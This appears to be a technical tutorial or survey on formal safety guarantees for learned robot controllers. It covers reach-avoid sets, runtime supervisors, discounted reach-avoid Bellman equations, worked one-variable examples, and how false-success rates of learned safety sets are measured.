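# Formal safety guarantees for learned controllers using reach-avoid sets and runtime supervisors

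## Background: safe sets, reach-avoid sets and supervised controllers

A learned controller is a program, usually a neural network, that has learned to steer a machine from data or by trial and error. Engineers cannot tell from the network's weights how it will behave in situations outside its training. Control theorists therefore often leave the network as it is and build the guarantee around it. They work out the reach-avoid set, which contains the states from which the machine can still reach its target without an accident. They then add a second program, the runtime supervisor, which overrides the network before the machine leaves that set. A computer can find the set almost exactly for small systems, but for larger ones researchers train another neural network to approximate it. The guarantee then depends on a learned component, which causes much of the difficulty in the subject.

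### States, safety and arrival

The state x of a system is the list of numbers that describes it at this moment: for a car, say, its position, heading and speed. Time advances in steps, and a function f gives the next state:

x⁺ = f(x, u, d)

The control u is the input the controller chooses, such as steering or thrust. The disturbance d covers inputs the controller cannot set, such as wind, a slippery patch or another vehicle's acceleration. Engineers rarely know d in advance, so they assume a bound on it and analyze the system under the worst disturbance within that bound. The usual formulation even lets the disturbance depend on the control just applied, which is deliberately pessimistic.

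Two regions of the state space define the task. The failure set holds the states the system must never enter, and the target set holds the states it should reach. The safety margin g(x) is positive outside the failure set, and the target margin l(x) is positive inside the target set. Safety means never failing. Liveness means eventually arriving. A robot can usually stay safe by never moving, as Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021), in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, point out, so safety alone is a weak demand. Three sets follow, each under the worst disturbance:

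- The safe set: states from which some controller keeps the system out of the failure set forever.
- The reach set: states from which some controller eventually brings the system to the target, with failures on the way ignored.
- The reach-avoid set: states from which some controller brings the system to the target in finite time without entering the failure set first.

A single function can encode the last of these. Hsu and colleagues give success a negative sign; with the signs turned so that positive means success, and with the disturbance added, the value function is

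V(x) = max over controllers, min over disturbances, of the best over t of min{ l(x_t), smallest g(x_s) for s ≤ t }

For a given arrival time t, the inner minimum is the smaller of the target margin at t and the lowest safety margin up to t. It is positive only if the system is in the target at t and has not failed by then. The rest of the formula takes the best arrival time and the best controller against the worst disturbance, so V(x) is positive exactly on the reach-avoid set.

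A system can be outside the failure set and still be unable to avoid entering it. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car that is two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour, which has not crashed yet but will. They also show that for a simple vehicle whose brakes can change its speed by at most one unit per unit of time, the highest safe speed at distance r from the wall is √(2r). At two units away, the highest safe speed is 2, and no control can prevent a crash if the vehicle is moving faster.

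A set is controlled invariant if some controller can keep the system inside it forever. The safe set is the largest controlled invariant set that contains no failure states. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from forward invariance, which means that the system never leaves the set while a particular controller is running. The difference matters in practice because a system that starts in the safe set can still fail if it runs the wrong controller.

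### An example small enough to solve by hand

Li, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiable Reachability Learning Using a New Lipschitz Continuous Value Function*, illustrate their method on a system with one state variable. With the regions moved, it becomes:

x⁺ = 1.01x + 0.01(u + d), with |u| ≤ 1 and |d| ≤ 0.5

The allowed region runs from −2 to 2, with margin g(x) = 2 − |x|, and the target runs from −0.2 to 0.2, with margin l(x) = 0.2 − |x|. Without control or disturbance, the state moves away from zero by 1 percent per step, so it drifts faster the farther it is from zero. The control is twice as strong as the disturbance, but its strength is fixed.

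Take a positive x. The hardest push toward the target is u = −1, the worst disturbance is d = 0.5, and together they give x⁺ = 1.01x − 0.005. The state stands still when 0.01x = 0.005, which happens at x = 0.5. Subtracting 0.5 from both sides gives

x⁺ − 0.5 = 1.01(x − 0.5)

so the state's distance from 0.5 grows by 1 percent each step, on whichever side it started. From 0.4 the state moves inward and enters the target after 111 steps. From 0.49 it needs 342. A milder disturbance only brings it in sooner, and since no step inward is longer than 0.015, the state cannot jump over a target 0.4 wide. Starting at 0.6, the state moves outward however hard the controller pushes, and it crosses 2 after 273 steps. Exactly at 0.5 there is a standoff, in which the system never fails and never arrives.

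By symmetry, the same holds for negative states, so the reach-avoid set is the open interval (−0.5, 0.5) and the safe set is the closed interval [−0.5, 0.5]. The value function V drops abruptly at the edge, from 0.195 just inside to −0.3 at 0.5 itself. It is 0.195 just inside because the controller can bring the state to within 0.005 of zero, but the worst disturbance can keep it from getting any closer. With no disturbance, the balance point would be at 1 and the interval would be twice as wide, so if the assumed bound on d is wrong, the computed edge will be too.

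### Why the overlap of two sets is not enough

The reach-avoid set is not, in general, the intersection of the safe set and the reach set. Hsu and colleagues give two reasons, which small changes to the example illustrate.

A state can be in both the safe set and the reach set but outside the reach-avoid set. One reason is that staying safe and reaching the target may need incompatible controls. Suppose the interval from 0.30 to 0.35 also counts as failure. A controller can hold the state close to 0.4 indefinitely, so 0.4 is in the safe set. A controller can also drive the state from 0.4 to the target if failures on the way are ignored, so 0.4 is in the reach set. But the steps are too short to jump over the failure interval, so no controller can do both, and 0.4 is outside the reach-avoid set.

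The other error is to exclude states that will eventually be forced out of the allowed region but can reach the target first. In the version that Li and colleagues published, the target is everything below −1, the allowed region is everything above −2, and the reach-avoid set runs from −2 to 0.5. The safe set begins only at −0.5, because below that point the drift and the worst disturbance together exceed full control. A state at −1.5 counts as a success because it is already in the target, even though the worst disturbance will later carry it past −2. Keeping only the overlap of the two sets would discard everything between −2 and −0.5.

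Whether that loss matters depends on the task. Hsu and colleagues mention a rule that a vehicle must not enter an intersection before reaching a point where conflicting traffic can see it. That rule only requires the vehicle to reach the point first. But if a machine has to keep operating afterwards, reaching a target from which an accident is unavoidable only delays the accident. With the target in the middle, this problem doesn't arise because the target is controlled invariant, meaning that once the state is between −0.2 and 0.2, a controller can keep it there forever.

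### The supervised controller

Engineers who do not trust a controller can put it in a system of three parts. The nominal controller, here the learned one, proposes an action that serves the task. A check tests whether taking that action from the current state would leave a safe way out. If the test fails, a fallback policy supplies the action instead; its only job is to keep the system safe or bring it to safety. Hobbs and colleagues call the three parts a primary controller, a monitor and a backup controller, while *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) places a monitor, a fallback policy and an intervention mechanism around the task policy. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) describes the design as attractive because the safety argument attaches to the check, so developers can retrain or replace the nominal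 controller without making the argument again. The same draft warns that a widely used way of certifying such systems violates the conditions that make this possible.

The nominal controller can also be a person. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in an F-16 during a turn of nearly 9 g, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic ground-collision system, which Hobbs and colleagues classify as a supervisor of this type, rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up.

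### Where grid computation stops

With one state variable, algebra is enough to find the set. Most systems have no formula for it, and the standard method, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, uses a grid over the state space. It stores a value at every grid point and repeatedly updates it from the values at the states that could come next, until the values stop changing or the time horizon ends.

The grid becomes too large as state variables are added, because M points along each axis and n state variables require Mⁿ points. For 101 points per axis, *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) gives 10,201 points in two dimensions, more than 10⁸ in four and more than 10¹² in six, where storing one number per point takes several terabytes. A robot arm with six joints has at least twelve state variables, a position and a velocity for each joint, so the same grid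 would need about 10²⁴ points.

Hsu and colleagues (2021) put the practical limit at about five continuous variables, and *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) puts it at roughly five or six. Faster hardware has helped mainly below that limit. In *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, Weekly and Bayen (2026) wrote a solver for graphics processors that handles a four-variable pursuit problem in 16 milliseconds on a grid of 31 points per axis, fast enough to run while a robot is moving. At 51 points per axis, a four-variable solve takes 0.22 seconds, nearly seven times what a control loop running 30 times a second allows. They state that the exponential growth is unchanged, and above four variables they recommend splitting the system into smaller parts or learning the value function.

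Gould, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Online, Reachability-Aware, Sampling-Based Motion Planning*, computed a value function for a model racecar with six state variables. They had to coarsen the grid, and the computation still took more than 115 hours on a powerful workstation. The result occupied 2.4 gigabytes, which at four or eight bytes per value means fewer than thirty points per axis if every axis has the same number. The controller that relied on it crashed before finishing three laps because interpolation between such widely spaced points was too imprecise.

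Even a fine grid gives only an approximation, because, as *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Hybrid Systems* (2026) notes, an exact answer would need infinitely fine steps in space and time. But the error shrinks in a known way as the grid spacing does, and engineers can refine the grid until the computed boundary stops changing. A neural network needs no grid and can handle many more variables, but it lacks this assurance. Weekly and Bayen describe learned values as quick to query but harder to certify.

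### Two questions about any guarantee

Researchers use "guarantee" for claims of very different strength. A guarantee may hold with certainty or only with some probability, and it may apply to a model or to the real machine.

The guarantee derived above holds with certainty for every state between −0.5 and 0.5 and every disturbance up to 0.5. Li and colleagues call this kind of guarantee deterministic and aim to provide it for sets that a neural network has learned. Much other work on learned sets gives a probabilistic guarantee instead, for instance that at most one in a thousand states drawn at random from the set will fail. One common tool is conformal prediction, which uses held-out samples to decide how much margin to add to a learned prediction. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) points out that the resulting set contains a future sample with the promised probability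 but need not be close to the full reachable set. A probabilistic guarantee also doesn't specify which states fail. If only one in a thousand states across a building fails, but those states cluster around a doorway that a robot passes every hour, the robot could encounter them far more often than that rate suggests.

*What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) distinguishes an abstract guarantee, which holds for a model, from an operational guarantee, which holds for a deployed system in its surroundings. If the model has a property and the assumptions connecting it to the real system are true, the real system has the property too. If an assumption is false, the proof is still correct but no longer applies to the real system. In the example, the assumptions are that a physical device follows the equation with the multiplier 1.01 and that its disturbance stays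 within 0.5, neither of which can be established by algebra.

A claim can therefore be certain if it is about the model, as most proofs are, while running the actual machine many times and counting the failures supports a probabilistic claim about the world. A claim about the world can be certain only if it is conditional on assumptions. In 104 papers on control, verification and runtime assurance, Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin found that 53.8 percent of the assumptions, counted by category, concerned modelling and only 8.5 percent concerned sensing and perception. They suspect that many analyses rely on an unstated assumption that sensing is accurate.

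## Learning a reach-avoid set

When a system has too many state variables for a grid, a computer can still learn the value function from simulated runs or from randomly chosen states. Both methods need an equation that relates the value of a state to the values of the states that can follow it.

### From a payoff to an equation

Leave the disturbance out for now and fix a sequence of controls. By the definition of V, the trajectory x₀, x₁, x₂, … then has the payoff

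P(x₀) = max over t of min{ l(x_t), smallest g(x_s) for s ≤ t }

Separate arrival at t = 0 from all later arrivals. Arriving at once is worth min{l(x₀), g(x₀)}. Every later arrival has g(x₀) among the margins in its inner minimum, so g(x₀) can come out in front, and what remains is the payoff of the trajectory that starts at x₁:

P(x₀) = max{ min{l(x₀), g(x₀)}, min{g(x₀), P(x₁)} } = min{ g(x₀), max{ l(x₀), P(x₁) } }

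Raising P(x₁) never lowers the right-hand side, so the best controls are those that lead to the best next state x⁺. This gives the reach-avoid Bellman equation:

V(x) = min{ g(x), max{ l(x), max over u of V(x⁺) } }

The value of a state is the larger of the value of stopping there and the value of continuing, capped at the state's safety margin. With a disturbance, the innermost term becomes "max over u, min over d of V(f(x, u, d))".

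### What goes wrong with summed rewards

Reinforcement learning improves a controller by trial and error, normally to maximize a sum of rewards. The reward at time step t is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is a number below 1, so later rewards count for less. An engineer can give a reward for reaching the target and a penalty for failure, but has to choose the size of the penalty, and a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty for a collision.

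Hsu and colleagues compared the two objectives on a simulated particle that moves upward at constant speed and can only steer sideways. With three box-shaped obstacles, the summed objective gave a reasonable set when the penalty equalled the reward and a worse one when the penalty was a tenth as large. Even with the larger penalty, the particle often passed close to the obstacles. A second course had two thin obstacles and a single target. When training runs ended only at the outer boundary, the summed objective produced policies that succeeded only from positions near the target. Under that rule, a policy can raise its total by passing through a thin obstacle to reach the target, because if reward and penalty are equal in size, two steps inside the obstacle subtract less than ten steps inside the target add. Ending each run at the first collision helped at the sides of the course, but in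 the middle the policies still ran into the obstacles. The reach-avoid objective gave correct outcomes everywhere except in some regions near the top edge of the set.

For the particle, Hsu and colleagues set the discount factor γ to 0.95 for the sums and to 0.9999 for the reach-avoid objective. In the sums, a reward 100 steps away therefore counted for 0.6 percent of its undiscounted value, and some of the failure may come from this lower γ.

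A differently designed sum of rewards can also encode the task exactly. *Physics-informed Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Analysis* (Hoshino and Nakahira, 2026) adds the remaining time to the state, freezes the system as soon as it enters the target or the failure set, and gives a reward of 1 if the system is in the target when time runs out. Without discounting, each run's total reward is 0 or 1, and the expected total is exactly the probability of reaching the target safely in time. The drawback is that the controller gets no signal until the end of a run, whereas the margins l and g show at every step how close the system is to success or failure.

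### Why the plain equation is not enough

A computer solves a Bellman equation by guessing a function, putting it into the right-hand side, and repeating with the result. If the right-hand side is a contraction, meaning that it multiplies the largest gap between any two functions by at most a fixed factor below 1, the equation has exactly one solution and every starting guess leads to it. The plain reach-avoid equation is not a contraction. Where neither margin determines the value, the update copies the next state's value unchanged, so if two guesses differ by 0.1 at the next state, their updates differ by 0.1 at the current one.

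The equation can also have several solutions. Suppose success meant either reaching the target safely or staying safe forever. The value function for this looser task satisfies the same equation, because postponing the decision by one step changes nothing in either case. In the one-variable example with the extra failure interval from 0.30 to 0.35, a system that starts between 0.35 and 0.5 can stay safe but never reach the target. The true value function is negative there, while the looser task's value function is positive. For their own version of the example, Li and colleagues constructed a solution whose positive region differs from the reach-avoid set.

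Even a correct value function can produce a controller that never reaches the target. *Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (Sharpless et al., 2026) gives an example with two states, 0 and 1, where each action names the next state and the target is state 1. Choosing 0 in state 0 leaves the target one step away, so without discounting both actions have the same value there. A controller that picks any action of highest value may then choose 0 at every step and never arrive. Discounting breaks the tie by making later arrival worth less.

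### Discounting as a chance of stopping

Hsu and colleagues treat γ as the probability that the run continues. If it stops now, the payoff is min{l(x), g(x)}. Averaging the two cases gives the discounted equation, here with positive values meaning success, as Sharpless, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Novel Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Formulations*, also write it:

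V_γ(x) = (1−γ) min{l(x), g(x)} + γ min{ g(x), max{ l(x), max over u of V_γ(x⁺) } }

To prove that this is a contraction, we substitute two bounded functions V and W into the right-hand side and subtract the results. The first term cancels. Taking the minimum or maximum of two numbers with the same third number never widens the gap between them, so the remaining difference is at most γ times the gap between max over u of V(x⁺) and max over u of W(x⁺). Suppose V has the larger maximum, attained at the control u*. W's maximum is at least its value at u*, so the gap is at most V − W at the state u* leads to. That is no more than the largest gap between V and W over all states, so each update multiplies the largest gap by at most γ.

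The discounted set lies inside the true one. The undiscounted right-hand side is never below min{l(x), g(x)}, so mixing in a share of that quantity cannot raise the result. The true V solves the undiscounted equation, so applying the discounted update to it gives a function that is nowhere above V. Repeating the update never raises the values, and they converge to V_γ. Every state with V_γ(x) > 0 therefore has V(x) > 0. The same reasoning applied to two discount factors shows that the larger γ gives a set at least as large. Hsu and colleagues also prove that the discounted set converges to the true set as γ approaches 1, provided that the true set has an interior and V is not flat along its zero boundary.

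Discounting can shrink the set considerably. In the original example, the true set extends to 0.5 on each side of zero, but the discounted set extends only to about 0.25 with γ = 0.95, 0.37 with γ = 0.99, and 0.499 with γ = 0.999. But a γ close to 1 makes convergence slow. The proof guarantees that the error halves within 14 updates of the whole function at γ = 0.95, but only within about 6,900 at γ = 0.9999. Hsu and colleagues found that a network learned poorly when training started at γ = 0.99, so in several experiments they started at 0.8 and raised γ toward 1 in stages.

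To learn without a model of the dynamics, the program stores Q(x, u), the value of applying u now and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each observed step from x to x⁺, it moves the stored number toward the right-hand side of the equation:

Q(x, u) ← Q(x, u) + α [ (1−γ) min{l(x), g(x)} + γ min{ g(x), max{ l(x), max over u′ of Q(x⁺, u′) } } − Q(x, u) ]

The learning rate α sets the size of the correction. Hsu and colleagues write the rule for costs, where lower is better, so it should take a minimum over the next action u′, but their Proposition 2 prints a maximum. As printed, the rule would score each state by the controller's worst next action. With finitely many states and actions, the rule with a minimum converges with probability 1 if the program keeps trying every state-action pair and lowers α at a suitable rate.

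### Discounting the margins

Discounting can also go into the payoff itself. Li, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Infinite-Horizon Reach-Avoid Zero-Sum Games via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, multiply each margin by γ raised to the time at which it occurs, so that a trajectory is worth

max over t of min{ γᵗ l(x_t), smallest γˢ g(x_s) for s ≤ t }

Multiplying by a positive number never changes a sign. A trajectory therefore has a positive payoff under this formula exactly when it had one before, and for every γ between 0 and 1 the positive region is the true reach-avoid set, with no need to move γ toward 1. The equation becomes

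V(x) = min{ g(x), max{ l(x), γ · max over u, min over d of V(f(x, u, d)) } }

and it is a contraction by the same argument as before.

The 2024 paper by Li and colleagues builds on this function, in part because it can be made continuous. Suppose the dynamics have Lipschitz constant L_f, so that two states a distance δ apart are at most L_f·δ apart one step later under the same inputs. After t steps they are at most L_fᵗ·δ apart, and their margins differ by at most L·L_fᵗ·δ, where L is the larger of the two margin functions' Lipschitz constants. Discounting multiplies that difference by γᵗ. If γ·L_f < 1, the discounted difference never exceeds L·δ, so the value function has Lipschitz constant L. In the example, L_f is 1.01, so any γ below about 0.9901 meets this condition. The undiscounted value function, by contrast, jumps at the edge of the set, and neural networks approximate such jumps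 badly.

Discounting keeps the set exact, but positive values become tiny for states that need many steps to reach the target. The state 0.49, which is 342 steps from the target, has an undiscounted value of 0.195. With margins discounted at γ = 0.99, its value is about 0.004, and at γ = 0.95 it is less than a billionth. A network with an error of 0.01 could get the sign of such a small value wrong. Li and colleagues report that in their experiments a small γ made the learned sets too small, while a large one destabilized training. They settled on 0.95 for a drone race and a highway maneuver, both of which take far fewer steps than the example.

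In *Solving Reach- and Stabilize-Avoid Problems Using Discounted Reachability*, Li, Gong and Herbert (2026) prove the corresponding result in continuous time: the value function is the only solution of a partial differential equation, in a generalized sense that allows kinks. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) proves that, for a reach-based value function, the solution of the differential equation is also the fixed point of the Bellman update. Reinforcement learning and Hamilton–Jacobi methods can therefore target the same value function.

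### The disturbance as an adversary

The "max over u, min over d" in the equation makes learning a game between the controller and the disturbance, in which the disturbance may depend on the current control but not on future ones. Li and colleagues (2024) train a controller network, a disturbance network, and a critic network that estimates the value of a state together with both inputs. Training alternates between updating the controller to raise the critic's estimate, updating the disturbance network to lower it, and updating the critic to reduce the mismatch between the two sides of the Bellman equation.

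This method relies on the disturbance network finding the worst input within the assumed bound. If the network finds only weaker inputs, states look safer than they are. Hsu and colleagues checked this in a pursuit game between two simulated cars. They sampled states from which the attacking car had got past the learned defender and tried 59,049 fixed sequences of defensive moves from each. In 33 percent of those states, at least one sequence stopped the attacker.

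### The disturbance as chance

Disturbances such as wind gusts are random rather than adversarial, so *Temporal Difference Learning of Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Value Functions* (Fontanari, Crestaz et al., 2026) learns a value function that gives the probability that a given policy reaches the target before it fails. The function equals 1 in the target, 0 in the failure set, and the expected value at the next state everywhere else. The method runs the policy in a simulator with random disturbances, stores each pair of successive states, and trains a network to give the first state the value it currently gives the second.

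The method needs neither a bound on the disturbance nor a formula for the dynamics, so it works for legged robots, whose feet make and break contact with the ground. It needs an existing policy to evaluate, since it does not train one. It also needs random disturbances that occur with the right probabilities, whereas the adversarial method needs only their limits. Finally, the system must eventually enter either the target or the failure set with probability 1. If it could stay outside both forever, the equation would again have several solutions, since any constant value in the region where it stayed would satisfy the equation.

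Fontanari and colleagues compared their method with that of Li and colleagues from 2024, starting with the one-variable system. They drew the disturbance from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, cut off at 4, and kept the control limited to 1. An adversary that always pushes with strength 4 can keep every state outside the target from reaching it, so the worst-case set is just the target. The probabilistic set is much larger because random pushes stronger than 3 in the harmful direction occur about once in 740 steps.

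The other two tests, the drone race and a simulated one-legged hopping robot, each had twelve state variables. To label the states for comparison, the researchers ran each policy 4,000 times from each of 1,000 states and counted a state as successful if they could show with high confidence that its success probability was at least 0.99. Fewer than 4.5 percent of the states remained unclear. At the standard thresholds, the probabilistic method produced fewer false successes and fewer false alarms in both tasks. In the drone race, the adversarial method could match it on false successes only with a stricter threshold, which pushed false alarms above 6 percent. For the hopping robot, the adversarial method's median rate of false successes over the test states was about 4 percent higher, though the best runs of the two methods were close. The probabilistic method raised almost no false alarms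 on this task.

The false alarms are partly due to the worst-case definition, since a policy can succeed from a state 99 times in 100 under random disturbances and still fail against an adversary. The drone race also used a disturbance bound of 2 m/s², twenty times the bound in Li and colleagues' original task. The false successes, however, come from errors in learning. A correct worst-case set would contain none, because a policy that succeeds against every disturbance within the bound also succeeds against random ones drawn from it. For the hopping robot, Fontanari and colleagues suggest that the disturbance network had not found the true worst case.

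The better accuracy took more computing. For the drones, collecting the data and training took 10,044 seconds, compared with 3,175 for the adversarial method. For the hopping robot, it took 30,647 seconds, compared with 361. Fontanari and colleagues also used the learned probabilities in a runtime supervisor, which switched to a fallback policy whenever the predicted chance of success fell below 99 percent. The predictions were too optimistic. At the noise level used in training, the hopping robot succeeded in 97.2 percent of runs with the supervisor and 90.8 percent without it. They attribute the shortfall from 99 percent to the nominal controller, which took the robot into states unlike those in the training data.

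In another test they removed the target and trained only on failures. The network labelled every state unsafe, including the 23.6 percent of test states that were safe. A function that is 0 everywhere satisfies the equation when no state is fixed at 1.

The equation with discounted margins can also handle random transitions. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the adversary's minimum with an average over random next states. It scales the margins so that a positive value, divided by the margin inside the target, is a lower bound on the probability of success. The bound is weak for long tasks. If a policy always arrives after exactly 200 steps and γ is 0.99, the bound is only 0.13, although the true probability is 1. Pan and colleagues compensate by estimating the average discount on successful runs, which gives a more useful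 but approximate number.

### Training on the differential equation

DeepReach, which Bansal and Tomlin published in 2021, uses no simulated runs. As the time step shrinks to zero, the Bellman equation for a task with a deadline turns into a partial differential equation. Write f for the rate at which the state changes, V(x, t) for the value at time t, ∂V/∂t for its rate of change in time and ∇V for its slope in the state variables. The equation is then

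min{ g − V, max{ l − V, ∂V/∂t + max over u, min over d of ∇V · f } } = 0

with V = min{l, g} at the deadline. The program draws random states and times, computes the network's slopes there, and adjusts the weights to bring the left-hand side closer to zero. It begins near the deadline, where the answer is known, and gradually works back to earlier times. This avoids storing a grid, but the program needs the dynamics as a formula it can differentiate. Fontanari and colleagues note that this rules out legged robots and black-box simulators.

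A network can satisfy the differential equation almost perfectly and still give the wrong answer. Hoshino and Nakahira study the version of the equation for random disturbances, in which all information about success and failure enters at the boundary. A network that is nearly constant inside the region has slopes close to zero, so it almost satisfies the equation there whatever its value. Hoshino and Nakahira found that training on the equation alone could settle on such nearly trivial solutions. They therefore train first on simulated runs, which bring the network roughly to the right function, and then gradually shift the weight to the differential equation. They tested this method on a car drifting at the edge of control, a problem with eight variables including time.

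### Tasks that continue after arrival

Sharpless and colleagues handle tasks in which the system must reach the target and never fail afterwards. They first solve the pure safety problem, which gives the best safety margin the system can maintain forever from each state. They then solve an ordinary reach-avoid problem whose target margin is the smaller of l and that value, so only target states from which the system can remain safe still count as targets. In the version of the example with the target below −1, no such state exists, so the new set is empty.

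Li, Gong and Herbert also require the system to settle inside the target. They first compute a region from which a controller can bring the system steadily toward a small controlled invariant set and then solve the problem of reaching that region safely.

Longer instructions can require a controller to remember what it has already done. If a robot has to visit two places in either order, the right move between them depends on which one it has already visited. Sharpless and colleagues add two state variables that record the best margin reached so far for each target. Work by So and colleagues extends the approach to a class of tasks in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "stay out of A until you reach B" or "keep returning to C". Their controllers use the history of the run, and a timer prevents the endless postponement in their two-state example.

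### Where the theorems stop

The convergence proofs above assume that each update sets the value of every state exactly. A network can only fit the updated values approximately, at a sample of states, and this fitting can increase the error that the Bellman update reduced. The combined procedure may not be a contraction, so there is no guarantee that it converges or that the region where the learned value is positive lies inside the true reach-avoid set.

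An error bound holds for any function W, including a network. Let ε be the largest difference, over all states, between W and the right-hand side of a discounted equation computed from W. Then W differs from the true solution by at most ε/(1−γ), because the distance between them is at most ε plus γ times itself. Guaranteeing a correct sign can require a very small ε. For the state 0.49 in the example, with margins discounted at γ = 0.99, ε would have to be below about 0.00004.

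Training reduces the average mismatch over sampled states, but the bound depends on the largest mismatch. Hoshino and Nakahira derive an error bound from average mismatches by assuming that the network and its mismatch are Lipschitz continuous, which rules out arbitrarily narrow spikes. But in many dimensions, even a fairly wide spike occupies a tiny share of the space. Ignoring constants, an average mismatch of one in a million over eight variables still allows a peak of about 0.2. Li and colleagues (2024) observe that deep reinforcement learning often stops at a poor solution with an average mismatch close to zero, so they certify their learned sets separately.

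Hsu and colleagues compared a table with a neural network on the particle task, which is small enough to solve both ways. With a table of 81 by 241 cells, the discounted sets stayed inside the true set at every γ they tried. With a network, they mostly stayed inside but had errors near the boundary, where a supervisor has to decide whether to intervene.

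## False-success rates: what simulated tests measure and what they can bound

The convergence proofs do not cover trained networks, so researchers measure how often a network is wrong. They sample states, check whether the learned value is positive at each one, run the policy from there in a simulator, and compare the outcome with the network's prediction. The resulting error rates are easy to misread because researchers divide by different totals and define failure differently.

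### Four outcomes and several denominators

If the network predicts success, the policy may succeed (a correct success) or fail (a false success). If the network predicts failure, the policy may fail (a correct failure) or succeed (a false failure). A false failure makes a supervisor intervene unnecessarily. A false success is the dangerous error, because the supervisor relies on a policy that will fail. The true failures are all the states from which the policy fails, whatever the network predicted.

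Papers use different names for a false success. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) calls it a false positive because "positive" means safe in that paper. *ConDR* (2026) and Fontanari and colleagues call it a false negative because they use "positive" to mean dangerous. Comparing the first paper's false-positive rate with those of the other two would therefore compare opposite errors.

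The denominator matters even more. Suppose a test covers 10,000 states, of which 2,000 are true failures. The false-success rate is 6.6 percent of the true failures, and the false-failure rate is 5.1 percent of the 8,000 states from which the policy succeeds:

| | Policy succeeds | Policy fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network predicts success | 7,592 | 132 | 7,724 |
| Network predicts failure | 408 | 1,868 | 2,276 |
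| Total | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |

The 132 false successes are 6.6 percent of the true failures but 1.7 percent of the predicted successes. If 6.6 and 5.1 percent were instead shares of the predicted successes and predicted failures, respectively, there would be about 560 false successes, or 28 percent of the true failures.

A supervisor acts on predicted successes, so its designer mostly wants to know what share of those will fail. That share depends on the mix of states in the test. If 8,000 of the 10,000 states were true failures, 22 percent of the predicted successes would be false at the rates in the table.

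### The rates of 2021

Hsu and colleagues reported some of the first such rates for learned reach-avoid sets:

| Simulated system | State variables | False-success rate | False-failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car that turns sharply | 3 | 6.6% | 5.1% |
| Car that turns less sharply | 3 | 7.9% | 2.5% |
| Lunar lander | 6 | 20% | 4% |
| Pursuit game between two cars | 6 | 23.3% | 6.7% |

Each single car drives at constant speed inside a large circle and must reach a smaller one at its center. The lander must reach a landing area without touching the terrain or the edges of the screen. In the pursuit game, the attacking car tries to reach a target before the defending car catches it. The pursuit test used every combination of 225 positions and 15 headings for each car, or 15⁶ (about 11.4 million) starting states, and ran the learned policies for 100 time steps from each.

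Readers cannot determine the denominator of these rates. Hsu and colleagues say they computed a confusion matrix, a table like the one above, with the simulated outcome as the "condition" and the network's value as the "predicted condition". In those terms, a false-success rate is normally a share of the true failures. But they give neither a formula nor the counts, so readers cannot convert the rates into shares of the predicted successes.

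The rates are also five years old and come from small networks. For every system in the table, they measure how well a network predicts the outcome of its own learned policy. In the pursuit game, they apply only to a defender that plays as the learned defender does.

### A stronger opponent

A run against one learned defender can't show that the attacker beats every defender, so Hsu and colleagues added the exhaustive test described earlier. They divided 50 time steps into ten intervals and let the defender hold one of three steering choices during each, which gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences. The attacker kept its learned policy. If the defender's best sequence left the game undecided, the researchers searched again from the point where it ended.

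The test used 500 sampled starting states. The search overturned 33 percent of the runs that the attacker had won against the learned defender. The true share is probably higher, since a defender that could change direction at every step would have more ways to win.

When the ordinary run ended in failure, the search gave a different result in only 1.2 percent of cases. Hsu and colleagues attribute these differences to the coarse intervals, since the learned defender, unlike the scripted ones, could react at every step.

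Some of the 33 percent may lie inside the true reach-avoid set. Hsu and colleagues describe one case in which the attacker seemed able to reach the target first. An odd turn by the defender then took both cars into a configuration that was rare in training, where the attacker's network was inaccurate. A better attacker might have won from the same start. The starting state is still a false success for a supervisor that has only this attacker's policy to fall back on.

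The two measurements therefore concern separate errors. The 23.3 percent covers only the network's errors in predicting the outcome against the learned defender. It does not cover the second error, which occurs when a better defender would have changed that outcome.

### Rates since 2025

More recent tests define failure more carefully, so their rates are hard to compare with the older ones. When disturbances are random, a single run from a state is weak evidence, so Fontanari and colleagues used 4,000 runs per state in their comparison. At their threshold of 0.99 and a confidence level of 99.5 percent, a state counts as a success if at most about 22 of those runs fail, and as a failure if 58 or more do. They left out the states in between, which are closest to the threshold and so the hardest to classify.

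Under this rule, a state counts as a true failure even if the policy succeeds from it 98 times in 100. A false success can therefore be a much milder error than in Hsu and colleagues' tests, where it meant the policy did not succeed at all. The gap of about 4 percent between the two methods on the hopping robot is a difference between false-success rates measured under this stricter rule.

Their experiment without a target also shows why a false-success rate should never be reported alone. That network had no false successes because it predicted failure everywhere. For this reason, *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* (2026) reports two numbers together. Recovery is the share of the true safe set that the network predicts to be safe. The collision rate is the share of predicted successes, meaning runs from states the network predicts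 to be safe, that hit an obstacle under the network's own policy.

The car has three state variables, so its true safe set can be computed on a grid. In that test, the older methods classified unsafe states inside dead ends as safe, while the new method missed some safe states. The drone has ten state variables, too many for a grid, so its reference set contains the states from which at least one of about a thousand random control sequences avoids every obstacle. This set omits safe states from which only an unsampled sequence would work.

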